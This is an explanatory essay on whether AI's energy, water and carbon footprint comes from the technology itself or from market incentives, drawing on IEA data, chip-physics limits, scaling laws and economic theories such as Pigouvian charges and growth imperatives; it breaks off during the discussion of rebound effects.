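# Is AI's environmental footprint inherent to the technology or a result of market incentives?

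## What is being asked, and which quantities decide it

The environmental footprint of artificial intelligence (AI) covers the electricity its computers use, the greenhouse gases and air pollution from generating that electricity, the water that cools the machines, and the materials and waste from making and scrapping hardware. Most of the computing happens in data centres, which are buildings full of networked computers with their own cooling and backup power. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, data centres of every kind, including many that have little to do with AI, used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. That is slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity.

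People disagree about why AI's environmental footprint is growing, though few dispute that it is. Some think large AI models inherently need this much electricity and hardware, while others think the footprint results from companies competing under prices that leave out environmental damage. If the technology is the cause, the remaining choices are to live with the footprint, clean up the electricity supply or use less AI. If incentives are the cause, different prices or rules could shrink the footprint without much change to the AI people use.

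### The two explanations

AI's footprint may be inherent to the technology because models perform enormous numbers of calculations to produce answers, and each calculation uses electricity and produces heat. More capable models have generally performed more calculations. The IEA estimates that energy use per AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year. Total consumption still rose, partly because users took up more demanding tasks, such as video generation and agents (systems that plan and carry out many steps on their own), which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. On this view, ownership and prices don't matter, because a state laboratory or charity running the same model on the same chips for the same users would use the same amount of electricity.

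The argument that AI's environmental footprint results from market incentives starts with the price of electricity. A company that runs a data centre pays for its power, but usually not for all the harm done by generating it. Economists call harm an externality when it falls on people other than the buyer and seller and isn't included in the price. Asthma downwind of a gas plant is an example, if neither the plant's owner nor its customers pay for it.

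Competition adds to the effect. A firm wastes some electricity if it answers every question with its largest model, but it may lose customers if it uses a smaller one. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA's main 2026 study of the subject, Spencer, Singh and colleagues (2026) judge that matching the model to the task could cut energy use substantially, and that competitive pressure and users' expectations push companies to deploy more capability than the task needs. They give no measurements to support this, so it is a well-informed hypothesis for now. They are more concrete about power supply. Developers in the United States who face long waits for a grid connection are planning their own gas plants, and 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas may be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in that country. The choice of gas may reflect companies' hurry to get power, since language models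 can run on electricity from any source.

### What "inherent" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for three different claims.

A footprint can be inherent in the sense that physics requires it, whatever the machine or economic system. Any practical computer needs some electricity and material, so some footprint is inherent in this sense. This does very little to answer the question, because hardly anyone is asking for AI to have no footprint at all.

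The footprint can also be inherent in today's methods, meaning that reaching a particular ability with current techniques takes at least a certain amount of computing. That claim can be checked only if it specifies the ability and a date. Spencer and colleagues cite research which found that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance has halved roughly every eight months. At that pace, an estimate of the minimum computing needed that was correct when written would be about eight times too high two years later.

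People may also call the footprint inherent when it is only typical of how companies now build and sell AI. For example, companies typically place an AI summary above search results whether or not the user wanted one, and power a new site with whatever generator they can get soonest. These practices may be very widespread and hard to change without being necessary for anything the model does.

People can easily shift from one meaning to another without noticing. Someone might argue that chips turn electricity into heat, so advanced AI needs a great deal of power, so the new gas plants are unavoidable. The first claim is about physics, the second is about current methods, and the third is about one industry's choice of fuel.

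### From a request to its emissions

Training is the computation that produces a model. A program runs through a very large body of examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model for its users. Companies count and sell much of this use in tokens, pieces of text that are often part of a word. Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026), three engineers at the Belgian university KU Leuven, estimate in their primer *The environmental impact of ICT* that a typical book is about 100,000 tokens long.

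Training probably uses less energy than inference, though it used to get most of the public attention. Rottenberg and colleagues report a 2022 breakdown from Facebook in which experiments took 10% of the power for machine learning, training 20% and inference 70%. Those figures cover recommendation systems as well as language models, and the split depends heavily on the application. Spencer and colleagues, writing four years later, say the balance has shifted decisively to inference. The split matters for the causal question because a company trains a model a limited number of times, while the amount of inference depends on how many people use the model and for what.

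Compute is the amount of calculation in either phase, usually counted in arithmetic operations. Most AI compute runs on accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that do many operations at once. These chips share data centres with other equipment. Servers use around 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre on average, while storage and networking use about 5% each, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, an earlier analysis from 2025. Cooling's share ranges from 7% in an efficient large facility to over 30% in a less efficient company-run one.

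Engineers measure that overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A perfect score is 1. Spencer and colleagues put the best large facilities at about 1.1 to 1.2 and older or company-run sites at 1.5 to 1.7. Lowering PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts total electricity by a quarter for the same computing. Only the building's designers can make most of that saving, because the cooling system and the local climate are hard to change afterwards.

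The last quantity needed to convert electricity use into emissions is carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour supplied. It can affect emissions more than the model itself does. Rottenberg and colleagues reproduce figures for two language models from 2022 of nearly identical size, Meta's OPT and BLOOM, which was built by an international research collaboration. Training BLOOM took about a third more electricity (433 megawatt-hours against 324) in a data centre with a worse PUE, but caused less than half the emissions (30 tonnes against 76), because its grid emitted 57 grams per kilowatt-hour and OPT's emitted 231.

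Put together, these quantities give an identity, a formula that is true by definition:

operational emissions = number of tasks × compute per task × energy per unit of compute × PUE × carbon intensity

Researchers already estimate training emissions in nearly this way. Rottenberg and colleagues describe the usual method as multiplying GPU hours by the power each GPU draws, then by PUE and carbon intensity. GPU hours times power gives the same energy as the first three terms.

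An example with invented numbers shows how the terms combine. Suppose a service handles 1 million tasks a day, each task takes 4 quadrillion operations, and the chips use 0.25 watt-hours (Wh) per quadrillion operations. Each task then uses 1 Wh at the chips, and a day's tasks use 1,000 kilowatt-hours. A PUE of 1.2 brings the building's total to 1,200 kilowatt-hours. On a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the service causes 480 kilograms of emissions a day.

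Moving the same service to a grid at 50 grams would cut its emissions to 60 kilograms. Keeping it on the original grid but using a smaller model that needs 1 quadrillion operations per task would cut them to 120 kilograms, provided the smaller model did the work well enough. If the operator instead bought chips that were twice as efficient, emissions would fall to 240 kilograms at the same level of use. But if the chips also lowered the price and use tripled as a result, emissions would rise to 720 kilograms, 50% more than at the start.

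That last case is an extreme rebound effect. A rebound effect is extra use, caused by an efficiency gain, that cancels part of the saving. When the extra use is large enough to raise total consumption, economists call this the Jevons paradox. The case also shows that a change in one of the identity's five terms may change another. The identity can obscure this by making the terms look independent, and it can't be used to calculate how much one affects another.

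### Who moves which term

Engineers have the most influence over compute per task, through model design, and over energy per unit of compute, through chips and software. Spencer and colleagues find that the performance per watt of leading AI chips has improved by 30 to 40% a year over the past decade. Engineers also set PUE when they design a data center, though someone else decides the budget.

Buyers and users affect the number of tasks. They also affect compute per task when they choose between a small model and a large one or ask for a long chain of reasoning. Suppliers affect the number of tasks too, since building AI into an existing product can add a great many tasks that no one asked for.

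Investors influence how much capacity the industry builds, and so how many tasks it can take on and how hard it has to look for customers. Spencer and colleagues put the cost of the data centres in their central projection at $3.9 trillion between 2026 and 2030, more than the companies can pay from their own funds. A loss of confidence in financial markets would therefore reduce the footprint even if the technology did not change.

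Carbon intensity is largely determined by electricity suppliers, the governments that regulate them, and the companies that choose where to build. It varies widely by place. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports IEA projections that in 2030 natural gas will supply around 60% of data centres' electricity in the United States, coal nearly half in China, and renewables around 70% in the European Union. Company reports can obscure a data centre's carbon intensity. Under market-based accounting, a firm that buys renewable energy certificates may count them against its emissions even when the grid serving its data centre is burning gas. Location-based accounting uses that grid's emissions, so it better reflects the emissions a given data centre causes.

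### What the identity leaves out

Besides carbon from running the machines, the footprint includes water, which needs two terms. Withdrawal is all the water a facility takes, and consumption is the part it doesn't return, mostly because the water evaporates. Rottenberg and colleagues cite IEA estimates for 2023 of around 5,500 billion litres withdrawn for data centres and 560 billion consumed, counting water for power generation and chip-making as well as for cooling. A litre matters more in a dry region than in a wet one. Evaporating water is often a cheap way to improve PUE, but it increases water consumption.

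The harm that air pollution does to health depends on the fuel, the filters and how many people live downwind, so two power plants with equal carbon emissions can do very different amounts of harm. A later section covers the monetary cost of that harm.

Embodied emissions come from making chips, servers and buildings rather than running them. They occur before the equipment does any work, so analysts have to spread them over its working life. A 2021 review that Rottenberg and colleagues cite put them at about 30% of emissions from information and communication technology as a whole. The share for AI hardware may well differ. It rises as electricity gets cleaner and when companies replace working chips early to keep up with rivals.

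### The scale, and how much of it is AI

The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data-centre electricity use grew by 17% that year, while global electricity demand grew by 3%. Consumption in AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. Spencer and colleagues' central projection is that the total will roughly double to about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of world demand. The IEA's newer outlook, from November 2026, has a similar figure of roughly 1,000 TWh if governments keep to their stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Kitson's figure of a 70% rise in emissions comes from the same outlook. If electricity use doubles from the same starting year while emissions rise by only 70%, average carbon intensity must fall by about 15%.

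AI accounts for only part of this, because data centres also run video streaming, banking, maps and most of the rest of the internet. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, the data scientist Hannah Ritchie gives the 2025 consumption of AI-focused centres as 155 TWh, a little under a third of the total. Spencer and colleagues expect these centres to use about 465 TWh in 2030, which would account for two-thirds of the growth in data-centre consumption over that period. The IEA counts a centre as AI-focused if it holds many servers with accelerators. This boundary is rough, since ordinary centres run some AI too.

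People outside the companies also don't know what the 155 TWh was used for. Ritchie works through a calculation from the IEA study in which 10 billion chatbot queries a day, at a generous 1 Wh each, would use 3.65 TWh a year, about 2% of the total for AI-focused centres. The rest must be some mixture of training, video, agents, business software, advertising, content moderation and AI features inside other products. Ritchie thinks the uses scattered across the internet are the most plausible answer, but companies publish no breakdown. Without one, the total can't show which explanation fits better. It would fit the technological explanation if the electricity went to demanding work that people want and could not get with less computing, and the incentives explanation if it went to features that suppliers added to keep up with each other.

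### A test for the evidence

Separating the two causes requires estimating how AI's footprint would change if the same chips, methods and models were available but prices, owners or rules were different. Growth figures alone are not enough to do this. Companies might, for example, have to pay for the damage from their electricity, a public body might own the data centres, or a regulator might require cleaner power. The part of the footprint that would disappear under such changes is due to incentives, and the rest is inherent in today's methods or in physics.

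Some terms of the identity are easy to judge as inherent to the technology or not. Carbon intensity can change greatly without any change to the model, as OPT and BLOOM illustrate. The operations a given model needs to produce a given token do not depend on who owns it. Compute per task is harder to judge because we have to measure whether a smaller model would have been good enough.

The test has two weak points. First, a tax or a ban may shrink the footprint simply by making people go without, which would not show that the same service was possible with a smaller footprint. So we also need to know whether users still got the service they wanted. Second, technology changes when prices change. If companies had paid for their pollution over the past decade, they might have developed different chips and models by now, in which case holding today's technology fixed understates the effect of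 incentives.

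## Theory from physics and computer science: how much energy large models need

If part of AI's footprint would remain however prices or ownership changed, it must be because of how much energy each calculation takes or how many calculations a capable model needs. Physics sets a minimum energy for a calculation. Nobody has derived a comparable minimum for the number of calculations, so the evidence on that number comes mostly from training many models and fitting curves to the results.

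### Landauer's limit and a real chip

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat a computer must release when it discards information. Erasing a bit means forcing a memory cell into a known state, say 0, whether it held a 0 or a 1 before. Two possible states become one, so the cell's entropy falls, and thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much entropy as the cell loses. They gain it as heat. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, a warm room, that comes to:

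1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

Real chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses Nvidia's H100, a leading data-centre GPU at the time, as its baseline. The H100 draws 700 watts and does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so each operation uses about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). That is about 250 million times the minimum for one bit.

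The comparison slightly overstates the chip's inefficiency, because one operation discards many bits. By Ho and colleagues' rough count, a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at a time. Even if each of those 480 transistors erased a bit, Landauer's limit would require only 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the H100 uses around 500,000 times that. Newer chips have not narrowed this gap much. Spencer and colleagues report that efficiency improves by 30 to 40% a year, which amounts to a factor of two or three over three years.

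Part of the gap comes from the need for reliability. Heat jostles electrons at random, and a transistor working at Landauer's limit would make constant errors, so Ho and colleagues allow 10 to 100 times more energy per switch. Much of the rest comes from moving data. They give about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation, 0.6 for sending one bit across the chip, and about 5 for fetching one bit from the main memory beside it. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much energy as a 16-bit operation.

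A chip sends a signal by charging a wire, and the energy this takes grows with the wire's length. Engineers have made transistors far smaller, which has cut the energy each switch uses, but the charge needed per centimetre of wire has hardly changed in 15 years or more. A modern chip contains kilometres of wire.

This strongly affects language models, because a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token. For a model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters, on Ho and colleagues' figures, reading all of them once takes about 5.6 joules, while the arithmetic for one token, at two operations per parameter, takes about 0.02. An operator with 100 simultaneous users can read the parameters once and produce a token for each user, which reduces the energy for reading memory to about 0.06 joules per token. Someone running the same model at home for one person can't share the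 reads in this way. Energy per token therefore depends heavily on how the operator organises the work, even when the model and the chip stay the same.

### How far conventional chips can improve

Ho and colleagues also estimated the maximum efficiency of the present kind of chip. They split the energy of an operation into switching transistors and charging wires, set an optimistic range for each quantity involved, and drew random combinations from those ranges. Their central estimate is about 200 times the H100's efficiency. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five either way, so the limit could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 1,000 times. If efficiency kept improving by 30 to 40% a year from 2023, chips would reach the 200-fold limit around 2040.

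That estimate is optimistic in one way, since it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and leaves out the energy used to move data to and from memory. It also covers only conventional designs, which are digital and electronic and keep memory separate from logic. Other designs could use less energy. Landauer's limit applies only to information that the computer erases, and *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes the only way around it, which is to use computations whose inputs can be reconstructed from their outputs and run them on circuits that recover their charge instead of losing it as heat. Ho and colleagues leave such circuits out because they are very hard to build.

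Some of the remaining waste looks more commercial than physical. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and Ho and colleagues calculate that running it at full capacity for five years would cost about $3,000 in electricity. A buyer who spends ten times as much on the chip as on its power has little reason to accept a slower chip that uses less. Versatility also increases energy use. The H100 has roughly ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier would need, even if only a third of them serve that kind of arithmetic. A more specialised chip could reduce this overhead, but it would run fewer kinds of program and presumably have fewer buyers.

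### What a lower error costs

The best evidence that AI's footprint is inherent to the technology concerns the number of operations that large models need. Before a language model can follow instructions, its developers train it to predict the next token in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. They measure how well it predicts by its loss. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a test text. The loss is 2.3 if the model always gives the correct token a probability of 10%, and 0.69 if it always gives it 50%.

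Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most of today's language models, at sizes from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Loss fell smoothly as compute rose, in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.05. A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law. The exponent is very small, which makes improvement expensive. For a 10% cut in loss:

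0.9 = (new compute ÷ old compute)^−0.05

new compute ÷ old compute = 0.9^−20 ≈ 8.2

Halving a language model's loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. On the same chips, electricity use rises roughly in proportion to compute. Changing the network's shape would help little, because Kaplan and colleagues found that varying its proportions 40-fold changed the loss by only a few percent.

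Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that Kaplan and colleagues had underrated the value of training on more text. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for making smaller adjustments as training proceeds) for runs of every length, which distorted the comparison. For ten times as much computation, they had recommended a model 5.5 times as large trained on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about equally, to a little over three times their original size.

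They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with the same amount of compute as the earlier Gopher, which has 280 billion. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests. It also needs about a quarter of the operations to produce each token, so running Gopher took roughly four times the necessary compute because a badly fitted curve had led to a model that was too large.

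Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the lowest loss any model can reach, because language itself is partly unpredictable. With the published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, which *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) repeats, the loss above E is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.15. Cutting that excess loss by 10% therefore takes only about twice the compute.

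This is less than a factor of eight because the 10% cut applies to the part of the loss above the floor, not to the total loss. If the floor is 1.7, close to the value Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a weak model with a loss of 2.7 is 1.0 above it. Cutting that model's total loss by 10% means shrinking the gap to 0.73, which takes about eight times the compute, as in the 2020 formula. For a strong model with a loss of 2.0, a 10% cut in total loss has to remove two-thirds of the gap, which takes about 1,300 times the compute.

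The last figure is very sensitive to where the floor is, and a replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), disputes the precision that Hoffmann and colleagues reported. But the agreement for weaker models helps explain why nearly all later studies still get an exponent near 0.05 when they fit a curve with no floor, a finding reported in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026).

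Chinchilla's recipe, about 20 training tokens per parameter, gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it ignores the compute needed to use the model afterwards. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* includes an example with 200 billion tokens of use, in which a model with 5.4 billion parameters, trained on a third more text, matches the loss of one with 7 billion. Total compute falls by only 2.6%, but each further token takes 23% less. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimate that developers now train leading models on up to 100 times more text than Chinchilla's recipe would suggest. The best size for a model therefore depends on how much people will use it, a market factor that the scaling law does not include.

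### Compute at the time of use

For several years, models improved mainly in ways other than lower loss. Pachocki (2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*) published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. The losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), but the models became much more capable in that time. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*), who attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

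In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and a program adjusts it to favour the attempts that earned a reward. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not capture this stage at all. Developers have used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributes it to reasoning models.

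Models that reason before answering need extra compute every time someone uses them. Each token takes about two operations per parameter whether or not the user reads it, so a 100-token answer preceded by 5,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 51 times the compute of the answer alone. Some methods explore several lines of reasoning and discard most of them, and an agent may repeat the process at every step of a long job. A later section gives measured energy for such tasks. Training also takes more compute, because the model has to write out its attempts before the training program can reward any of them.

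Some problems require long chains of reasoning, and today's models fail at them without the extra steps, so the energy this reasoning uses is arguably inherent to the technology. But companies can adjust the length of the reasoning, so one that uses the same long chain for a recipe request is making a product decision.

### Whether this demand has a ceiling

Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, argue that reasoning models have removed the limits that used to restrain computing's energy use. Between 2010 and 2018, the world's data centres did 550% more computing on about 6% more electricity. Wiesner and colleagues credit this partly to better equipment and partly to saturation, meaning that growth in each new use, such as video streaming, slowed once the market was full or people had no more attention to give.

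The finite supply of good human writing used to limit language models. Once models had trained on most of it, more compute brought less improvement, and developers turned to smaller and more efficient designs. Reasoning models, however, can generate their own practice material through reinforcement learning, and they can search longer for a better answer to any question. By this argument, more compute is always useful. Wiesner and colleagues conclude that even if hardware became 10 times more efficient and software 1,000 times more efficient, developers would probably use the gains for deeper reasoning and wider use.

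They also say that efficiency is running into physical limits. This is plainly right for cooling and other overheads, since the best sites already have a PUE close to the minimum. It seems overstated for chips, because Ho and colleagues' central estimate leaves room for a 200-fold efficiency gain. But the main argument doesn't depend on this, because unlimited demand would cancel out even a gain of that size.

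The inference from "more compute always helps" to "people will always want more" is harder to accept. Wiesner and colleagues describe reasoning as improving with exponential investment in compute. If each equal improvement in quality costs ten times as much as the last, a paying customer will soon reach one that isn't worth the money. Many tasks also reach a point where further reasoning adds little or nothing, such as when a proof checker has accepted a proof or a letter is in decent French. Demand therefore has a ceiling, which depends on prices and on what the work is worth to someone. That ceiling will rise as compute gets cheaper, a market question covered in a later section.

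Human attention may not limit agents as it limited earlier waves such as streaming, because a person can watch only one video at a time but can start a hundred agents and leave them running. The argument is also stronger for open-ended work such as drug discovery, where a better result keeps its value, than for ordinary chatbot questions.

Wiesner and colleagues offer no measurements of how demand responds to price or quality. Their evidence of expansion is a set of company plans, such as OpenAI's stated goal of adding a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, and they describe the companies and countries involved as being in an arms race. Such plans fit the market incentives explanation at least as well as the view that growth is inherent to the technology. The same is true of their proposed remedies, which are caps on resource use and taxes that would make heavy computing viable only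 where its social value justifies it. A tax could hold demand down only if the technology itself were not forcing it up.

### How fast the constants move

A scaling law describes one family of methods over the range tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, treats these laws as local empirical models because different experimental conditions give different slopes. Better methods can lower the compute needed to reach a given level of performance without changing the shape of the scaling curve.

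The eight-month halving that Spencer and colleagues cite is an estimate of this kind. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which gives a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If the halving takes eight months, two years of better methods would cancel the eightfold increase in the worked example above.

Other measurements give slower rates, at least for small models. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses the records of a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. Efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year, which means a halving every 18 months. With a rough allowance for better training data, the factor rises to about 2.2 a year. Patel and Han trained small models with each year's published recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from model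 design. Multiplied together, those gains amount to a halving about every 13 months.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the historical gain in efficiency to the replacement of an older type of network, the LSTM, by the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. Developers with small compute budgets gained much less from that change than those with large ones. Efficiency therefore depends partly on scale, since some of the best gains are available only to developers already training very large models.

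The most recent evidence is harder to use. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's published figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Treating the earlier trend as a property of the technology would have been badly wrong within months.

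OpenAI's chart doesn't show whether a given loss now takes less energy, because it plots losses by date and omits the compute behind them. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would still like to see the same plot against training compute. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research and much more compute at once. If so, the electricity used for training probably went up. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of test data, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely.

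### The brain's 20 watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and an H100 draws about 35 times as much. The brain shows that matter can be arranged to reason on very little power, so no law of physics requires a gigawatt for intelligence. But it doesn't show that anyone can manufacture such an arrangement, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI's energy use is unnecessary, as people often claim. The brain stores and processes information in the same tissue and relies partly on analogue signals. It also works slowly. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while an H100 runs through nearly two billion cycles a second. Ho and colleagues' 200-fold estimate excludes analogue designs and designs that compute inside memory, so we can't use it to judge how close a brain-like machine might come to the brain's efficiency.

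The comparison also leaves out learning. A brain running at 20 watts uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years. Training BLOOM took 433 megawatt-hours, about 120 times as much, and produced a model that could do far less than a 20-year-old. But people can copy a trained model onto any number of machines, while every child has to learn from the start. The child also starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how to include that in the energy comparison.

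A comparison between brains and chatbots also depends on whether it measures power or energy. A brain uses 1 Wh in three minutes, and Ritchie's generous estimate for a chatbot query is also 1 Wh. A chatbot may well use less energy than a brain on a piece of writing that would take a person an hour. Counting the whole body, which uses about 100 watts, would favour the chatbot further. However, most of this energy isn't actually saved, because the person's brain and body keep using energy when a chatbot takes over the work.

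### Which kind of "inherent" this supports

Very little of today's footprint is inherent in the sense that physics requires it. If Ho and colleagues' central estimate is right, conventional chips at their efficiency limit would use about 0.5% as much electricity per operation as an H100, and Landauer's theoretical minimum is thousands of times lower still.

The theory supports the claim that the footprint is inherent in today's methods. Training a transformer to a particular loss with this year's best recipe takes a fairly predictable amount of compute, which no tax or change of ownership will alter in the short run. The claim goes out of date quickly because this amount has been halving every 8 to 18 months. It also covers only compute per task and, for a given generation of chips, energy per unit of compute.

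None of this theory helps determine whether the footprint merely reflects how companies typically build and sell AI. Scaling laws estimate how much compute it takes to reach a lower loss, but not how many developers need to train such a model or which tasks require it.

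## Theory from economics and politics: how incentives could produce the footprint

Physics and scaling laws leave many decisions to people, such as how many models to train, how large a model answers each question and which power plant supplies the data centre. There are three common explanations of why those decisions might make the footprint larger than it needs to be. Companies may use too much electricity because they don't pay for the damage it does, the economic system may force them to keep expanding, or companies and states may be competing to stay ahead of one another.

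Critics of the industry tend not to separate these explanations. Li (2026), in *The Thermodynamics of Capital*, an essay for the socialist magazine *Monthly Review*, blames the shifting of ecological costs onto communities, the accumulation of capital and an arms race among a few large firms. All three explanations may be true, but they call for different remedies. A charge on pollution directly addresses damage that companies don't pay for, but it might barely slow an arms race. Li doesn't expect market mechanisms to stop the expansion.

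### Unpaid damage

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the British economist Arthur Pigou set out the standard theory of costs that businesses impose on others. A company keeps using a resource until the last unit is worth only what the company pays for it. If other people bear part of the cost, the company uses too much.

In an invented example, a data centre pays 8 cents for a kilowatt-hour, and generating it does another 4 cents of harm to people downwind. The company will run any job worth more than 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, including jobs worth 9 or 10 cents that cost society 12. Pigou's remedy is a charge equal to the external damage, here 4 cents. The company then drops every job worth less than 12 cents and keeps the rest, so even a correct charge leaves some pollution.

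A charge can also change how companies do the work they keep, but only if it falls on the harm itself. A flat charge on electricity costs a wind-powered data centre as much as a gas-powered one, so it gives the gas-powered one no reason to switch. This is partly why Hebous and Vernon-Lin, writing for the International Monetary Fund in *Carbon Emissions from AI and Crypto Are Surging*, prefer a broad carbon price coordinated across countries. As a second-best measure, they suggest a tax on data centres' electricity of 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 5.2 cents if it covers local air pollution, with credits for buying zero-emission power.

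Many governments currently give data centres tax breaks. *Limits to AI Growth* (Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker, 2025) cites an investigation which found that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Facebook had received $800 million in tax breaks for data centres that created 837 permanent jobs, or nearly $1 million per job.

Pigou's theory of unpaid damage is a good explanation for one term of the emissions identity, dirty electricity, but a rather weak one for another, the number of calculations. On Ho and colleagues' figures, a 3.2-cent charge would add about $1,000, or 3%, to the $33,000 cost of an H100 and five years of its electricity. Few companies would redesign a model for that. But the same $1,000 is a third of the electricity bill, and if the charge fell on carbon, it could easily determine whether the power comes from a gas plant or a cleaner source.

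Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling "AI against sustainability"*, doubt that carbon pricing has done much about AI so far. They write that the price has been too low, that the impact of a single prompt may be almost negligible even though the total is large, and that companies are unlikely to limit prompts voluntarily. None of this contradicts Pigou. If a prompt does very little harm, the correct charge is very small, and the prompt should go ahead if it is worth more than that to the user. A more serious difficulty, which Hebous and Vernon-Lin also raise, is that companies could move their computing to countries without a charge.

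### Expansion as a requirement of the economic system

Eco-Marxists, who extend Marx's analysis of capitalism to its effects on nature, don't think a correct price would solve the problem. Li calls the ecological crisis of AI "not a market failure awaiting a market correction". They argue that a company has to reinvest its profits in expansion or lose its market to rivals. More efficient chips make computing cheaper, which increases use and profit, and the company spends the profit on more chips.

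The "curse" in *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* (Foster, Clark and York, 2010) is the Jevons paradox. Li applies the paradox to Nvidia's recent AI chips. Each generation did more operations per watt than the one before, but AI's total energy use kept rising.

Reinvested savings alone would not make electricity use grow. Suppose electricity were a company's only computing cost and new chips halved the electricity per operation. If the company spent all the savings on more computing, it would do twice as many operations on the same amount of electricity. Its electricity use would rise only if new money came in from customers or investors.

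*Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025. Some writers attribute such sums to a surplus of capital that investors need to place somewhere. A paper from Queen's University in Canada, for example, recommends redirecting surplus investment into housing, energy resilience and publicly governed technology.

In *Growth imperatives*, Richters and Siemoneit (2019) ask how far firms, households and states pursue growth by choice and how far they are forced to. An earlier version, *The contested concept of growth imperatives*, identifies technological innovation as the reason firms must invest beyond replacing worn-out equipment. This seems right for AI, since a software company whose rivals have all found a cheaper way of working can't carry on as before. But this pressure only forces companies to invest in whichever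 technology is winning, which needn't use more electricity.

Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) criticises the industry more broadly, tracing AI back to lithium mines, Amazon warehouses and datasets that researchers built without people's consent. Crawford argues that making AI depends on exploiting energy and minerals, cheap labour and data (quoted in Şimşek, *Information is Physical*). If so, a carbon charge would correct the price of only one of several underpriced inputs. Hogan and Lepage-Richer go further in *Extractive AI*, arguing that AI is too closely tied to mining, fossil fuels and capitalism for emissions reporting or "frugal AI" to resolve the harms.

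Supporters of degrowth, a planned reduction of production and consumption in rich countries, often reach similar conclusions without relying on Marx's theory of profit. According to *Overview over the first decade of LIMITS* (2026), degrowth has become more influential since 2021 in LIMITS, a community of computing researchers who take scarcity as their starting point. They tend to favour limiting total resource use (sufficiency) over making each task more efficient.

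### Problems with the growth argument

Rebound effects are weaker evidence for a growth imperative than its supporters suggest, because they can occur without one. As *The Specter of Jevons Paradox* recounts, the economist Harry Saunders showed in 1992 that better energy efficiency raises total energy use in standard growth theory under a wide range of assumptions. Producers in those models don't have to expand to survive, but they still produce more when production gets cheaper.

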